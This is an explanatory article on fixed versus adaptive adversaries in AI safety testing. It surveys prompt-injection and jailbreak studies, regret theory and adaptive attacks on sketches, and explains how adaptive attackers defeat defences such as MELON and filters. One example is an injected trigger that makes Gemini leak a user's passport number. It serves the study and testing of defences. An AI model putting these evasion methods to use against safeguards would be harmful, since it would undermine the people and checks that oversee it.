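# Fixed and adaptive adversaries in safety testing

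## What makes a test adversary fixed, reactive or learning?

AI safety testers borrow a practice from computer security. They attack the system themselves, before anyone else does, and count how often the attack works. The attacking side of the test is called the adversary, and it can be a file of prompts, a program, a second language model or a person. Some adversaries work through a list written in advance, while others choose each move based on what has happened so far. This difference can decide the result of the test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive attacks on twelve published defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero.

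### One email assistant, three adversaries

Suppose a user asks an assistant built on a language model, which can read and send email, to summarise the two latest messages. One is from a stranger and contains an instruction to send a confirmation to an outside address. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends it. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest based on this setup, in which 839 participants made 461,640 submissions.

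The stranger's message is a *prompt injection*, meaning instructions hidden in material that a model reads and intended to divert it from its user's task. In a *jailbreak*, the attacker is the user, who writes an input that gets the model to do what its developer forbids. Usage varies. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) classes jailbreaks as "direct" prompt injections and the email kind as "indirect". Here, "prompt injection" without an adjective means the indirect kind.

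The *target* is the system under test and its defences, so it includes both the model and, for example, a filter that screens incoming mail. An *attempt* is one input from the adversary and the target's response. A *judge* decides whether the attempt succeeded. In the email contest, a program could be the judge, because the assistant either called its sending tool with the right address and text or did not. Jailbreak attempts are rarely this easy to judge. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) used a classifier model to judge whether each reply was an instance of the forbidden behaviour.

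A tester could attack the email assistant in three ways.

With a fixed list, the tester takes 100 injected emails from a file, sends each one once and counts the successes. The assistant's response to one email doesn't change the emails that follow.

When the attacker can rewrite its attacks, the tester gives a language model one task and ten tries. After each failure, the model receives some information about what happened and writes a new email. A *run* is everything from the first attempt at the task until the test stops. The attacker's *history* is the earlier attempts and outcomes it can see, *feedback* is the information it receives after an attempt, and its *budget* is the limit of ten tries.

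A trained attacker is a model that has gone through thousands of such runs before the test, and whose developers adjusted its weights according to what worked. Even its first email to this assistant draws on that training.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*, using scenarios from a public prompt injection contest. In the first arm, the model GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack with no access to the target. In the second, GPT-5.5 could query the target and revise its attack before submitting. In the third, GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained specifically to attack, had the same kind of access. Attacks succeeded more often in each successive arm.

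An attacker may get detailed feedback or learn only that an attempt failed. Participants in the email contest never saw the assistant's reply, but they learned which objectives their message had met, such as reaching the model or getting past the defence. GPT-Red's querying tool can return the target's full sequence of actions, the probabilities it gave to each piece of text, and comments from judge models.

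Test results are usually summarized by the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of runs in which the adversary reaches its goal. Some sources instead use ASR for the share of single attempts that succeed. ASR@k is the share of cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, report both single-attempt ASR and ASR@k for an attacker they trained. On the office tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, 3.4% of the attacker's single injections worked against the model GPT-5.6-Terra, while at least one of ten injections worked in 17.7% of cases.

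The k in ASR@k gives the number of attempts but doesn't show whether the adversary learned anything between them. In the benchmark from *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), ASR@15 counts up to fifteen attempts by an attacker that reads every reply before writing again. Yin and colleagues use almost the same label for an attacker that wrote its ten injections without seeing a reply.

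### The definitions in symbols

On attempt t, the adversary sends input aₜ and then receives feedback yₜ. The history before attempt t is hₜ₋₁ = (a₁, y₁, …, aₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁).

- A **fixed adversary** draws its whole sequence from one distribution, (a₁, …, aₖ) ~ P, and no y enters into P.
- A **reactive adversary** draws each attempt from a rule that takes the history as input, aₜ ~ π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁). The rule π stays the same throughout.
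- A **learning adversary** uses the rule πₙ in run n and revises it before the next run, πₙ₊₁ = U(πₙ, Hₙ), where Hₙ is the record of run n and U is the updating method.

Testers can check whether an adversary is fixed by swapping in a target that answers differently while keeping the adversary's random draws the same. A fixed adversary will produce the same attempts, word for word. The tester may stop at the first success, which leaves the remaining attempts unsent but does not change them. A reactive adversary's attempts start to differ once the target's answers do. This is *within-run adaptation*, a change in behaviour caused by earlier outcomes in the same run.

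Online learning theory, the mathematics of repeated decisions against an opponent, distinguished fixed from reactive adversaries earlier, under other names. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) contrasts an "oblivious" setting such as weather prediction, where the sequence can be treated as fixed before play starts, with an "adaptive" one such as the stock market, where other agents respond to the player's moves. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines the distinction formally. In each round t, the player chooses an action xₜ and suffers a loss fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) that the adversary controls. The adversary is oblivious if this loss depends only on the current action xₜ.

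A fixed adversary settles the attempts themselves in advance, but a reactive adversary can also settle in advance how it will respond. Arora and colleagues let the adversary prepare all its loss functions before play begins, and it loses no power by doing so, because each function takes the player's whole sequence of actions as input. Similarly, an attack script with the rule "if the assistant refuses, send email B, otherwise send email C" is complete before the test starts, but the adversary is still reactive because the email it sends depends on what the assistant does.

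Arora and colleagues place adversaries with bounded memory between the two extremes. The losses these adversaries set depend on the current action and the m actions before it, so an oblivious adversary has m = 0. Attackers built from language models often have a similar limit for practical reasons. The one that Bayoumi and colleagues used receives its last six attempts, with each reply cut to 500 characters. It fits the theory only loosely, because it wrote those six attempts with even older replies in its context, and their wording may still reflect those older replies.

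One example of an updating method U is the reinforcement learning that Yin and colleagues use to train a small language model to write injections. For each task, the model writes a group of candidates, and each candidate gets a reward of 1 if the target carries out the injected task and 0 otherwise. In the basic form of the method, candidate i gets the score Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/(σ + ε), where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training then makes the model more likely to write high-scoring text and less likely to write low-scoring text.

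If every candidate fails, every reward equals the mean, so all the scores are zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. If a single injection has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, a group of ten contains a success only about 1% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). An adversary designed to learn can therefore fail to learn in practice. Yin and colleagues had this problem with current frontier models and got around it by training the attacker on weaker targets first.

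### Where the run begins and ends

The line between reactive and learning adversaries is less solid than the definitions suggest. Join all the runs of a learning adversary end to end and treat them as one long history. Then define a single rule

Π(aₜ | H₁, …, Hₙ₋₁, hₜ₋₁) = πₙ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁),

where πₙ is what comes out when U has processed the records H₁ to Hₙ₋₁ in turn, starting from π₁. (If the updates involve chance, the random draws go into the record too.) Nothing about Π changes from one run to the next. A learning adversary is a reactive adversary with a longer history, and which name it gets depends on where the tester says that a run starts and stops.

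Whether an adversary counts as reactive or learning can depend on what counts as one run. Wallace and colleagues set GPT-Red to extract data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. The attacker could choose which scenario to work on next and carry lessons from one to another. It is a learning adversary if each scenario is a separate run, because experience passes between runs, but a reactive one if the whole session is a single run. The reinforcement learning attack of Nasr and colleagues updates the attacker's weights while it works on a single defence. If the entire attack counts as one run, this attacker is reactive even though its weights change, because the training procedure is part of an unchanging rule for getting from past outcomes to the next attempt.

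The boundary also determines how large the budget appears. Shi and colleagues searched for a single piece of text, which they call a trigger, that would make Google's Gemini 2.0 leak a user's passport number by email. The search method that succeeded most often needed 2,700 queries to the model to find its best trigger. They then tested that trigger, unchanged, on conversations not used in the search. A tester who counts only this final measurement sees a fixed adversary with one attempt per conversation, while one who also counts the search sees a reactive adversary with thousands of attempts.

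GPT-Red's attack on a vending machine business run by another AI agent in OpenAI's office has the same structure. GPT-Red tried many messages in a simulation before attacking the real system, and those trials were not visible from the real system.

A workable convention is to count a run from the adversary's first attempt at a task and treat everything earlier as preparation. But preparation can take most of the effort, so a count of attempts means little unless the tester also reports what the adversary did beforehand and against which system.

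### Random, varied and still fixed

An adversary that sends a different email each time, with unpredictable wording, may still be fixed, though it is easy to mistake for a reactive one. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) allows for this in its definition of an oblivious adversary, which may choose its sequence at random as long as it does so in advance.

The trained attacker of Yin and colleagues learned from many successes and failures, and it randomly generates ten different injections for every test case. It is still a fixed adversary, because its weights are frozen during the evaluation and it sees no replies, so no injection depends on the results of the others. Wallace and colleagues compared two copies of an attacking model, giving each the same number of queries to the target. One copy made independent tries, while the other made its tries in sequence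 and could refine them. The independent copy is fixed, even if its attacks are inventive, because it cannot use the result of one try to improve the next.

A subtler example is a control experiment by Bayoumi and colleagues, in which the attacker was fixed by the definition above but appeared to react. They hid the target's replies from the attacker and told it only that each attempt had failed. It kept rewriting its prompt with its earlier ones in view. But the run ended at the first success, so "failed" was the only message it could receive. That message carried no information about the target, so the attacker could have written all ten prompts in advance.

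*Replay* means sending recorded attempts again in the same order, regardless of how the target responds, so it also produces a fixed adversary. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from their contest against models that had not been part of it. Many of the emails' writers had reacted to feedback as they wrote, but the replayed emails stayed the same regardless of the new models' responses. A reader therefore cannot tell an adversary's type from the text of its attacks.

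### Two meanings of "adaptive attack"

The research literature uses "adaptive" for two separate properties, sometimes within one paper.

In machine learning security, the older sense of "adaptive" describes how an attack is designed. *Adversarial examples* are inputs, typically images, altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong, and in the 2010s researchers published many defences against them that soon failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) likewise uses the term for attacks "specifically designed to target a given defense". Neither definition requires the attacker to respond to anything during the test, so *defence-aware* is a less ambiguous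 name for this property.

The other sense comes from online learning, where the adversary reacts to outcomes as they arrive. Bayoumi and colleagues call a test static when the attacker gets one prompt from a fixed benchmark, and adaptive when it gets several tries and may rewrite the prompt. Their attacker knows only what the replies reveal about the defence it faces, so it would not count as adaptive under the definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The triggers of Shi and colleagues are the reverse case. They call an attack adaptive when the defence was in place during the search for a trigger, but the finished trigger stays the same from one test conversation to the next.

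Since either property can occur without the other, there are four combinations.

| | Attempts ignore outcomes during the run | Attempts react to outcomes during the run |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed without knowledge of the defence** | The stock injection template that Yin and colleagues use as a baseline, the same for every target | The attacker of Bayoumi and colleagues, which rewrites a jailbreak up to ten times against a defence nobody has described to it |
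| **Designed with knowledge of the defence** | The text that Shi and colleagues tune against a defended Gemini 2.0, then plant unchanged in calendar entries | The contest participants of Abdelnabi and colleagues, who could read how the defences worked and got feedback on every submission |

Comparing rows within one column shows what an adversary gains from knowing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues made this comparison with MELON, a defence against prompt injection. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, and raises an alarm if the model still makes the same tool calls. Both versions of their attack used an automated search that reacted to outcomes. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the search had no information about MELON, and 95% of the time when it had full details of the paper and the implementation.

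The ambiguity also explains an apparent disagreement. Tramèr and colleagues insist that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, while later researchers run automated ones by the thousand. Tramèr and colleagues meant analysing a particular defence to find its weak part, which people did in their thirteen case studies by reading papers and source code. Reacting to a refusal is far easier to automate. Even so, the MELON result suggests that their claim is out of date, because once the search had the details of the defence, it quickly found a way to exploit them.

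### One conversation or many

The definitions don't specify whether the attempts in a run share a conversation. The attacker and the target have separate histories, and a test can keep one while erasing the other.

In the default protocol of Jain and colleagues, the attacker remembers everything and the target starts afresh on every attempt, as when a person opens a new chat window after each refusal and keeps notes. They also tested a variant in which the target remembered the earlier exchanges. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies jailbreaks within a single conversation, where an attacker may begin with harmless questions and work towards the forbidden one, and each reply depends on the whole conversation so far. After each reply, the attacker in this framework can go on to the next turn, retry the current one, roll back to an earlier turn, or stop. A run that rolls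 back to the beginning therefore spans more than one conversation.

An adversary can hold a long conversation and still be fixed. Zhang and colleagues distinguish "online" attacks, which write each prompt based on the replies so far, from "offline" attacks, which plan the whole series of prompts beforehand. An offline attacker that sends its prompts exactly as planned is fixed, even though the target's answers build on one another. Several published methods plan the series in advance but reword a prompt when the target refuses it. They are reactive, because even one such response to an outcome is enough.

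In the harder levels of the email assistant contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues added each submission to the mailbox without keeping the participant's earlier failures. An ordinary inbox would keep them, so an assistant asked to summarise recent mail might read several failed attempts from the same stranger together.

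## Why can reacting succeed where fixed attacks fail?

A reactive attacker can use each failure to choose a better next attempt. How much this helps depends on what the attacker learns from each failure and whether that information is still true on the next attempt. A guessing game shows both factors.

### One gap among 1,023

Suppose an attacker can write its email to the assistant in versions numbered 1 to 1,023, and a filter blocks all but one. Each version is equally likely to be the unblocked one. The attacker has ten tries and wins if one email gets through.

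A fixed attacker picks ten different numbers in advance and finds the gap with probability 10/1,023, or about 1%. No other list of ten does better, because every number is equally likely to be the gap.

Now suppose each blocked email comes back with a hint, "higher" or "lower", pointing toward the gap. A reactive attacker starts in the middle, at 512, and then always tries the middle of the range that remains. If the gap is at 700, it sends 512, 768, 640, 704, 672, 688, 696 and 700, and gets through on the eighth try. Each miss rules out just over half of the possible places, leaving 511 of the original 1,023, then 255, and so on. After nine misses only one place remains, so ten tries always find the gap. The fixed attacker would need 512 tries for an even chance and 1,023 to be certain.

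Both attackers send at most ten emails, but the reactive attacker has more emails to choose from. A fixed list contains ten numbers. The reactive attacker's rule contains all 1,023, because its second try can be either of two numbers, its third any of four and its tenth any of 512, and 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023. The hints determine which of these numbers it sends in a given run. In general, if a miss can produce F different messages, k tries can cover at most

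1 + F + F² + … + Fᵏ⁻¹

places. With three possible messages, ten tries could cover 29,524 places. With only one, such as a bare "blocked", the sum is k, and the reactive attacker covers no more places than the fixed list.

Hints can also be wrong. Let each hint be right with probability q, and let the attacker trust it anyway. There are 2ʲ⁻¹ places that the attacker would reach on try j, and it reaches the right one only if all j − 1 earlier hints were correct. Its chance of success is therefore

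(1/1,023) × [1 + 2q + (2q)² + … + (2q)⁹].

| What the filter does | Ten fixed tries | Ten reactive tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gap stays, hints always right | 0.98% | 100% |
| Gap stays, hints right 90% of the time | 0.98% | 44% |
| Gap stays, hints right 60% of the time | 0.98% | 2.5% |
| Gap stays, no hints | 0.98% | 0.98% |
| Gap moves at random after every try | 0.97% | 0.97% |

If q is one half, the hint is a coin flip, every term in the brackets equals 1, and the attacker's chance of success falls back to 10/1,023. A defender can therefore protect a gap by making feedback noisy, but a little noise is not enough. If one hint in ten is wrong, the attacker still succeeds 44% of the time.

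In the last row, the filter moves the gap to a new random place after every try, so a hint describes where the gap used to be. Each try has a 1/1,023 chance of success regardless of earlier tries, so either kind of attacker succeeds within ten tries with probability 1 − (1,022/1,023)¹⁰.

Language models resemble both kinds of filter. Their weights usually stay the same between attempts, so a weakness in them remains. But a model typically samples its replies at random, so the same email may fail once and succeed the next time.

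If a filter's gap doesn't move, a successful search for it also produces a fixed attack. Once the attacker has found the gap at 700, anyone can send version 700 through that filter on the first try, without feedback. The trigger that Shi and colleagues found for Gemini was a fixed attack of this kind. Against another filter with its own random gap, version 700 has only a 1/1,023 chance of getting through. So a fixed list's success rate depends heavily on whether someone has already searched the same target.

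### Ignoring the history is always an option

In the table, the reactive attacker never does worse than the fixed one. The best reactive attacker never does, whatever the target. A reactive adversary's rule may ignore the outcomes in the history, so every fixed policy is also a reactive policy. If S(π) is the probability that policy π succeeds against a given target within k attempts, then

sup S(π) over reactive policies ≥ sup S(π) over fixed policies,

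where "sup" means the highest value that policies in the set can reach or approach. Adding policies to a set cannot lower its best value.

In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give a version of this argument for prompt injection against agents that use tools. They compare attackers that see the full public record of the agent's actions with attackers that see only part of it. An attacker with the full record can ignore the extra part, so the best attacker with the full record does at least as well as the best with a partial one, if the agent, the mix of tasks and the budgets are the same. They note that this does not prove that any particular trained attacker will do better with the full record, although theirs did gain from feedback in tests.

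The inequality compares the best policies, which actual tests rarely use. A reactive attacker that misread the hints, going lower when the filter returned "higher", would find the gap only if it was at 512. Its success rate would be 1/1,023, a tenth of the fixed attacker's. A language model that drops a promising approach after one refusal could likewise do worse than a good fixed list of attacks.

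The budget must also limit the same thing for both attackers. A reactive attacker has to wait for each reply, while a fixed attacker can send everything at once. If both have one hour, and ten replies take that long to arrive, the fixed attacker might send all 1,023 versions and be certain to succeed.

The inequality becomes an equality under several conditions.

An attacker with only one attempt has no history to react to when it chooses its attack. It may still have learned from earlier runs or studied the defence, but a fixed attacker can do both too.

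Adaptive attackers also have no advantage over fixed ones when the feedback is uninformative. If the run stops at the first success and every failure brings the same message, as in the control experiment of Bayoumi and colleagues, the attacker can write all its attempts in advance. Random messages unrelated to the target are no more useful, because a fixed attacker could generate similar messages itself and react to those.

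A third case is a deterministic target that the attacker can already simulate. Let the target's answer be yₜ = T(a₁, …, aₜ), where the attacker knows the function T. Before sending anything, the attacker can choose a₁, compute y₁, use that to choose a₂, and continue until it has the whole list. For example, an attacker with an exact copy of the filter can run the higher-or-lower search in private and then send only version 700. The target must be deterministic for this to work. If the filter places its gap at random when the test begins, a copy of its program doesn't reveal where the gap is, and the hints become useful again.

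Feedback also adds nothing when attempts succeed or fail independently and the attacker knows each input's chance of success. Let p(a) be the chance that input a succeeds, regardless of earlier attempts, and let p* be the highest such chance. No policy has more than a 1 − (1 − p*)ᵏ chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, and a fixed attacker reaches this limit by sending the best input k times. The moving gap is an example, with p* = 1/1,023. If the attacker does not know the chances, feedback can help it find the best input.

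Whether feedback helps an attacker can depend on the attacker's goal. Suppose the gap does not move, the filter returns only "blocked" or "delivered", and the attacker wants as many deliveries as possible from ten emails. Any fixed list averages 10/1,023 deliveries. A reactive attacker can try different numbers until one works and then repeat it. If the first delivery comes on try j, the attacker gets 11 − j deliveries, so the average is (10 + 9 + … + 1)/1,023 = 55/1,023, which is 5.5 times as many.

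### Regret against an opponent that remembers

In online learning theory, the defender is a player who takes an action Xₜ in each round t and incurs a loss fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) between 0 and 1. The loss can depend on the player's earlier actions only if the adversary is adaptive, meaning it can react to them, rather than oblivious.

Nobody can guarantee a small loss against an adversary that may make every action bad. Theorists therefore measure *regret*, the difference between the player's loss and the loss of the best single action, repeated in every round. The ordinary definition is

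R(T) = max over y of E[ Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y) ],

where T is the number of rounds and E is the average over the player's random choices. *Policy regret*, the alternative that Arora and colleagues proposed, is

P(T) = E[ Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) ] − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y).

The formulas differ in their second terms. Ordinary regret substitutes the alternative action y in one round at a time and leaves the player's earlier actions unchanged. Policy regret substitutes y in every round from the start, so it includes how the adversary would have responded. The two are equal against an oblivious adversary, because the losses it sets don't depend on the player's earlier actions.

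Arora and colleagues' proof of their main negative result can be explained with an example about filters. An operator chooses between filter A and filter B every day. An attacker watches the first day's choice without attacking. If the operator chose A, the attacker disrupts the system on every later day, whichever filter is then in use. If the operator chose B, the attacker never attacks. The loss is 1 on a day with an attack and 0 otherwise.

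An operator who tosses a fair coin on the first day can expect (T − 1)/2 days of attacks, or 499.5 over 1,000 days. The ordinary regret is zero because neither filter leads to a loss on the first day, and switching filters on a later day would change nothing, since the attack depends on the first day's choice. But an operator who had used B throughout would have had no losses, so the policy regret is 499.5, and it grows with every further day.

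This adversary reacts only once, but its reaction is permanent. Arora and colleagues used it to prove that no player can guarantee sublinear policy regret against adaptive adversaries with unbounded memory. Sublinear means that the regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows, which is the usual standard for learning. If there are k actions, at least one has a probability of 1/k or more of being the player's first. If the adversary punishes that action, policy regret is at least (T − 1)/k. No algorithm does well against every such adversary, though a player may still do well against many of them.

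Low ordinary regret can be a bad sign. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds an action the adversary always answers with the maximum loss in the next round, then keeps playing it. The algorithm loses heavily, but its regret stays small because every alternative looks equally bad by the ordinary definition.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* includes a game in which ordinary regret and policy regret conflict. The player earns ½ in a round for repeating the action of the previous two rounds, 1 for switching after two identical actions, and 0 whenever the previous two actions differ. Leaving aside the first two rounds, a player that never switches earns about 500 in 1,000 rounds, which is the best possible. Its ordinary regret is also about 500, because the formula assumes the player could have earned 1 by switching in every round and ignores how each switch would change later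 payoffs. Any player with low ordinary regret in this game must earn very little. The paper also proves that the conflict disappears when two self-interested players both use stable learning algorithms, meaning that a few changed moves by the opponent have little effect on what the algorithm does.

Ordinary regret assumes that the adversary would have behaved the same way if the player had acted differently (Arora, 2026, *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*). A tester who replays recorded attacks against a new target makes a similar assumption.

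### What changes when the adversary forgets

Learning becomes possible again if the adversary's memory is limited to the last m actions. Arora and colleagues showed how to convert an ordinary learning algorithm into one with sublinear policy regret against such an adversary. The player divides the rounds into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and repeats one action throughout each batch. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers only the current action, so it sets the same losses it would set for a player that had always chosen that action. The learning algorithm then receives the batch's average loss as if the batch had been a single round.

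If the original algorithm has ordinary regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the new algorithm's policy regret is at most

τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the original algorithm's regret over T/τ batches, times the batch length. The second accounts for the m rounds at the start of each batch in which the adversary still remembers the previous action, and the third covers the rounds left over at the end. With a million rounds, a memory of three actions, batches of 100 rounds and R(J) = 3√J, the terms are 30,000, 30,000 and 100, so the bound is about 0.06 per round. Longer batches would shrink the second term and enlarge the first. For algorithms whose ordinary regret grows as √T, the best batch length gives policy regret that grows as T^(2/3).

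Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better method could avoid this slower learning. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, showed that, in general, no method can. Even if the adversary remembers only one previous action and the player sees the loss every action would have caused in each round, some adversary forces policy regret of at least T^(2/3)/(500 log₂ T) over T rounds. Against an oblivious adversary, the player could keep regret to around √T. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, so a single round of memory makes a noticeable difference, although constants and logarithms affect the actual figures.

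Learning can be impractical even when the adversary has a short memory. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies games in which each action also changes the state of the world. The player chooses a whole policy, which assigns an action to every state at every step. With two actions, four states and five steps, there are 2²⁰ such policies, more than a million. If the adversary can respond to similar policies in completely different ways, the player may have to try nearly all of them. The paper obtains policy regret that grows as √T by also requiring that the adversary's way of responding not change over time and that similar policies get similar responses.

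Arora reaches the same √T rate when the player sees only part of the state, and extends the method to adversaries who never fully forget but whose memory fades at a geometric rate. The paper's motivating examples include attackers who probe a cybersecurity system and adapt to its defences. Such attackers may not satisfy the method's conditions, since a person who keeps notes does not have to forget anything.

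### A guarantee that breaks when inputs depend on answers

A result from research on data compression is closer to the gap game. A *linear sketch* compresses a long list x of n numbers into a short list Ax of k numbers. The system usually draws the matrix A at random once and then keeps it. A program can use the sketch to estimate properties of the original list, such as its geometric length (the square root of the sum of squares).

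Compression can give different inputs the same sketch. For example, a sketch that keeps only the sum of two numbers gives 0 for both (0, 0) and (5, −5), although the second has a length of about 7. Every linear sketch with k smaller than n has such pairs, but because A is chosen at random, an adversary doesn't know in advance which inputs they are.

This works extremely well for inputs chosen in advance. Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) explain the standard guarantee in *The Cost of Compression*. For any one input, the chance that a random matrix leads to a relative error above ε is at most about e^(−cε²k), where c is a constant. For Q inputs, the chance of at least one such error is at most Q times as large. The number of inputs can therefore grow exponentially with k before errors become likely.

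This calculation requires that the inputs do not depend on the matrix A. Once an attacker has seen some answers, its next input can depend on A through them, even if it never sees A itself. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved that no linear sketch withstands such inputs unless it is almost as long as the original list. Their attack works against any shorter sketch, even if the program that reads the sketch has unlimited computing power, and uses a number of queries that grows only polynomially with k.

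The attacker in their proof sends random vectors and asks whether each one is long or short. The program's answer depends only on the part of a vector that lies along the directions A measures. A vector that lies along them more than usual looks longer than it is, so for some choice of scale the program answers "long" slightly more often for such vectors. A single answer reveals very little, so the attacker collects many vectors that got the answer "long" and computes the direction they have most in common, which lies almost entirely among the directions A measures. The attacker then repeats the process to find more of these directions. When only a few of them remain unknown, the attacker sends vectors that avoid the known ones, and the program no longer has enough information to judge their length.

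The same dependence can arise without an attacker. Hardt and Woodruff cite, for example, a grocery store that uses a sketch of its transactions to estimate which products sell best. The store changes its stock accordingly, which changes future sales, so the sketch's later inputs depend on its earlier outputs.

Later work established how many queries an attack needs. Ahmadian and colleagues designed an attack that takes roughly k² queries and reacts only once. The attacker draws every query from the same distribution, as a fixed signal direction plus random noise, and the program returns +1 or −1 for each. The attacker then multiplies each noise vector by its answer, adds up the results and rescales the sum to length 1. The part of the sum that misleads the program grows in proportion to the number of queries Q, while the length of the sum grows only as √Q, so after rescaling the misleading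 part grows as √Q. Almost the entire attack is a fixed list of queries, and the answers affect only the final input.

Their proof shows only that either the program makes many errors during the queries or the final input defeats the estimator that is optimal for those queries, which may not be the one the program uses. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) removes this limitation with an attack that changes its noise from one round of queries to the next. At a constant level of accuracy, about k² log k queries force a round in which close to half the program's answers are wrong, about as many as if it were guessing. This holds even if the program has access to the matrix, the attack algorithm and everything that has happened so far, and can change its method after every query.

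Known defences withstand roughly k² adaptive queries, so this limit is nearly exact. Doubling k roughly squares the number of fixed queries a sketch can handle, but only about quadruples the number of adaptive ones. The defences add noise to each answer, or compute it from a random part of the sketch, so that the answer reveals less about A. In experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, programs that added more noise were less accurate at first but accumulated error more slowly, much as unreliable hints slow the search for the gap.

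Adaptive inputs can also make a task require far more memory. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) presents a theorem about programs that process a stream of data. For any number w, there is a problem that a program can solve with memory proportional to log² w if the stream is fixed in advance, but that needs memory of at least w if an adversary can choose the stream in response to the program's outputs.

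These theorems are about particular algorithms and do not give a query limit for attacks on a language model. Ahmadian and colleagues note that many attacks on image classifiers also add up small random changes that push the output in one direction, but leave open whether the same mechanism explains both.

Reacting helps an attacker much less when the algorithm has no secret to learn. In *Tight Bounds on the Cost of Adaptivity for the Meyerson Sketch*, Cohen, Gribelyuk and colleagues (2026) studied an algorithm that decides where to open facilities, such as warehouses, as customers appear one at a time. For each customer, it either opens a facility at the customer's location, which costs f, or serves the customer from the nearest existing facility, which costs the distance d. It opens a new one with probability d/f, or with certainty if d exceeds f. It makes a fresh random draw each time,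 so past draws reveal nothing about future ones, as with the moving gap.

The effect of reacting can be measured by comparing two runs on the same sequence of customers. In the first, an adversary sees which facilities are open and chooses each new customer accordingly. The second repeats the finished sequence with new random draws. A difficult sequence raises the cost of both runs, so the ratio of their costs isolates the effect of reacting. The expected total costs differ by at most a factor proportional to log Δ / log log Δ, where Δ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between customers, and some adversaries achieve a factor of that order.

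The adversary still has some advantage because past draws determined which facilities opened, and those facilities stay open. It can see them and place the next customer where they serve badly. The effect on the distance costs alone can be much larger, up to a factor proportional to Δ.

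## How far do defences fall when attackers adapt to them?

Researchers who try to break a published defence often report two attack success rates, one for a fixed set of attacks and one for attackers who adapted to that defence. The second is usually much higher. The gap depends on the attacker, the model behind the defence and the test cases, so the same defence can look almost useless in one study and fairly strong in another.

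### From image classifiers to chatbots

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods for detecting images altered to fool a classifier. Many of the methods missed altered images even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Carlini and Wagner then broke all ten by choosing a suitable loss function for each, which is the number that an attack program minimises. If this number is small only when the classifier errs and the detector misses the alteration, the program will search for images that fool both. The attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defeated more defences for image classifiers in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues defeated another thirteen in 2020.

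Attacks on images are easy to automate because a program can change every pixel slightly and calculate the effect. Attacks on text are harder to automate because a prompt consists of separate word pieces, called tokens, and swapping one can change the reply unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues cite a well-known attack that takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to tune just 20 tokens. Skilled people working by trial and error often do better than automated attacks.

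Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, compared experienced human testers with automated jailbreaks. The testers attacked four defended versions of the model Llama 3 8B, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three testers could try the same request independently. Against the three open-source defences, the testers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined, where a request counted as broken if any of the six worked. Against the fourth, Cygnet, the testers succeeded 70% of the time, whereas Cygnet's developers had reported 0% for the attacks they tried.

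Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the two sets of figures, because the automated attacks had one turn of conversation, while 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench took more than one. The longer conversations may explain part of the gap, regardless of any difference in skill. The automated results were also a poor guide to which defence people would find harder to break. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than a related defence called RR, but the human testers broke Cygnet more often.

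### Twelve defences and four ways to attack

Nasr and colleagues chose twelve defences that take four different approaches.

| Approach | Defences | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Mark off untrusted text, repeat the user's request after it, or add wording that a program has tuned against known attacks |
| Train the model | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Adjust the model's weights using examples of attacks |
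| Filter the text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate detector to classify text as safe or unsafe, and block what it flags |
| Keep a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a hidden check whose result should change if the text contains an injection |

In all their attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidates, scores them against the target and uses the promising ones to write the next batch. The attacks differ in who or what writes the candidates and in how much the attacker can see.

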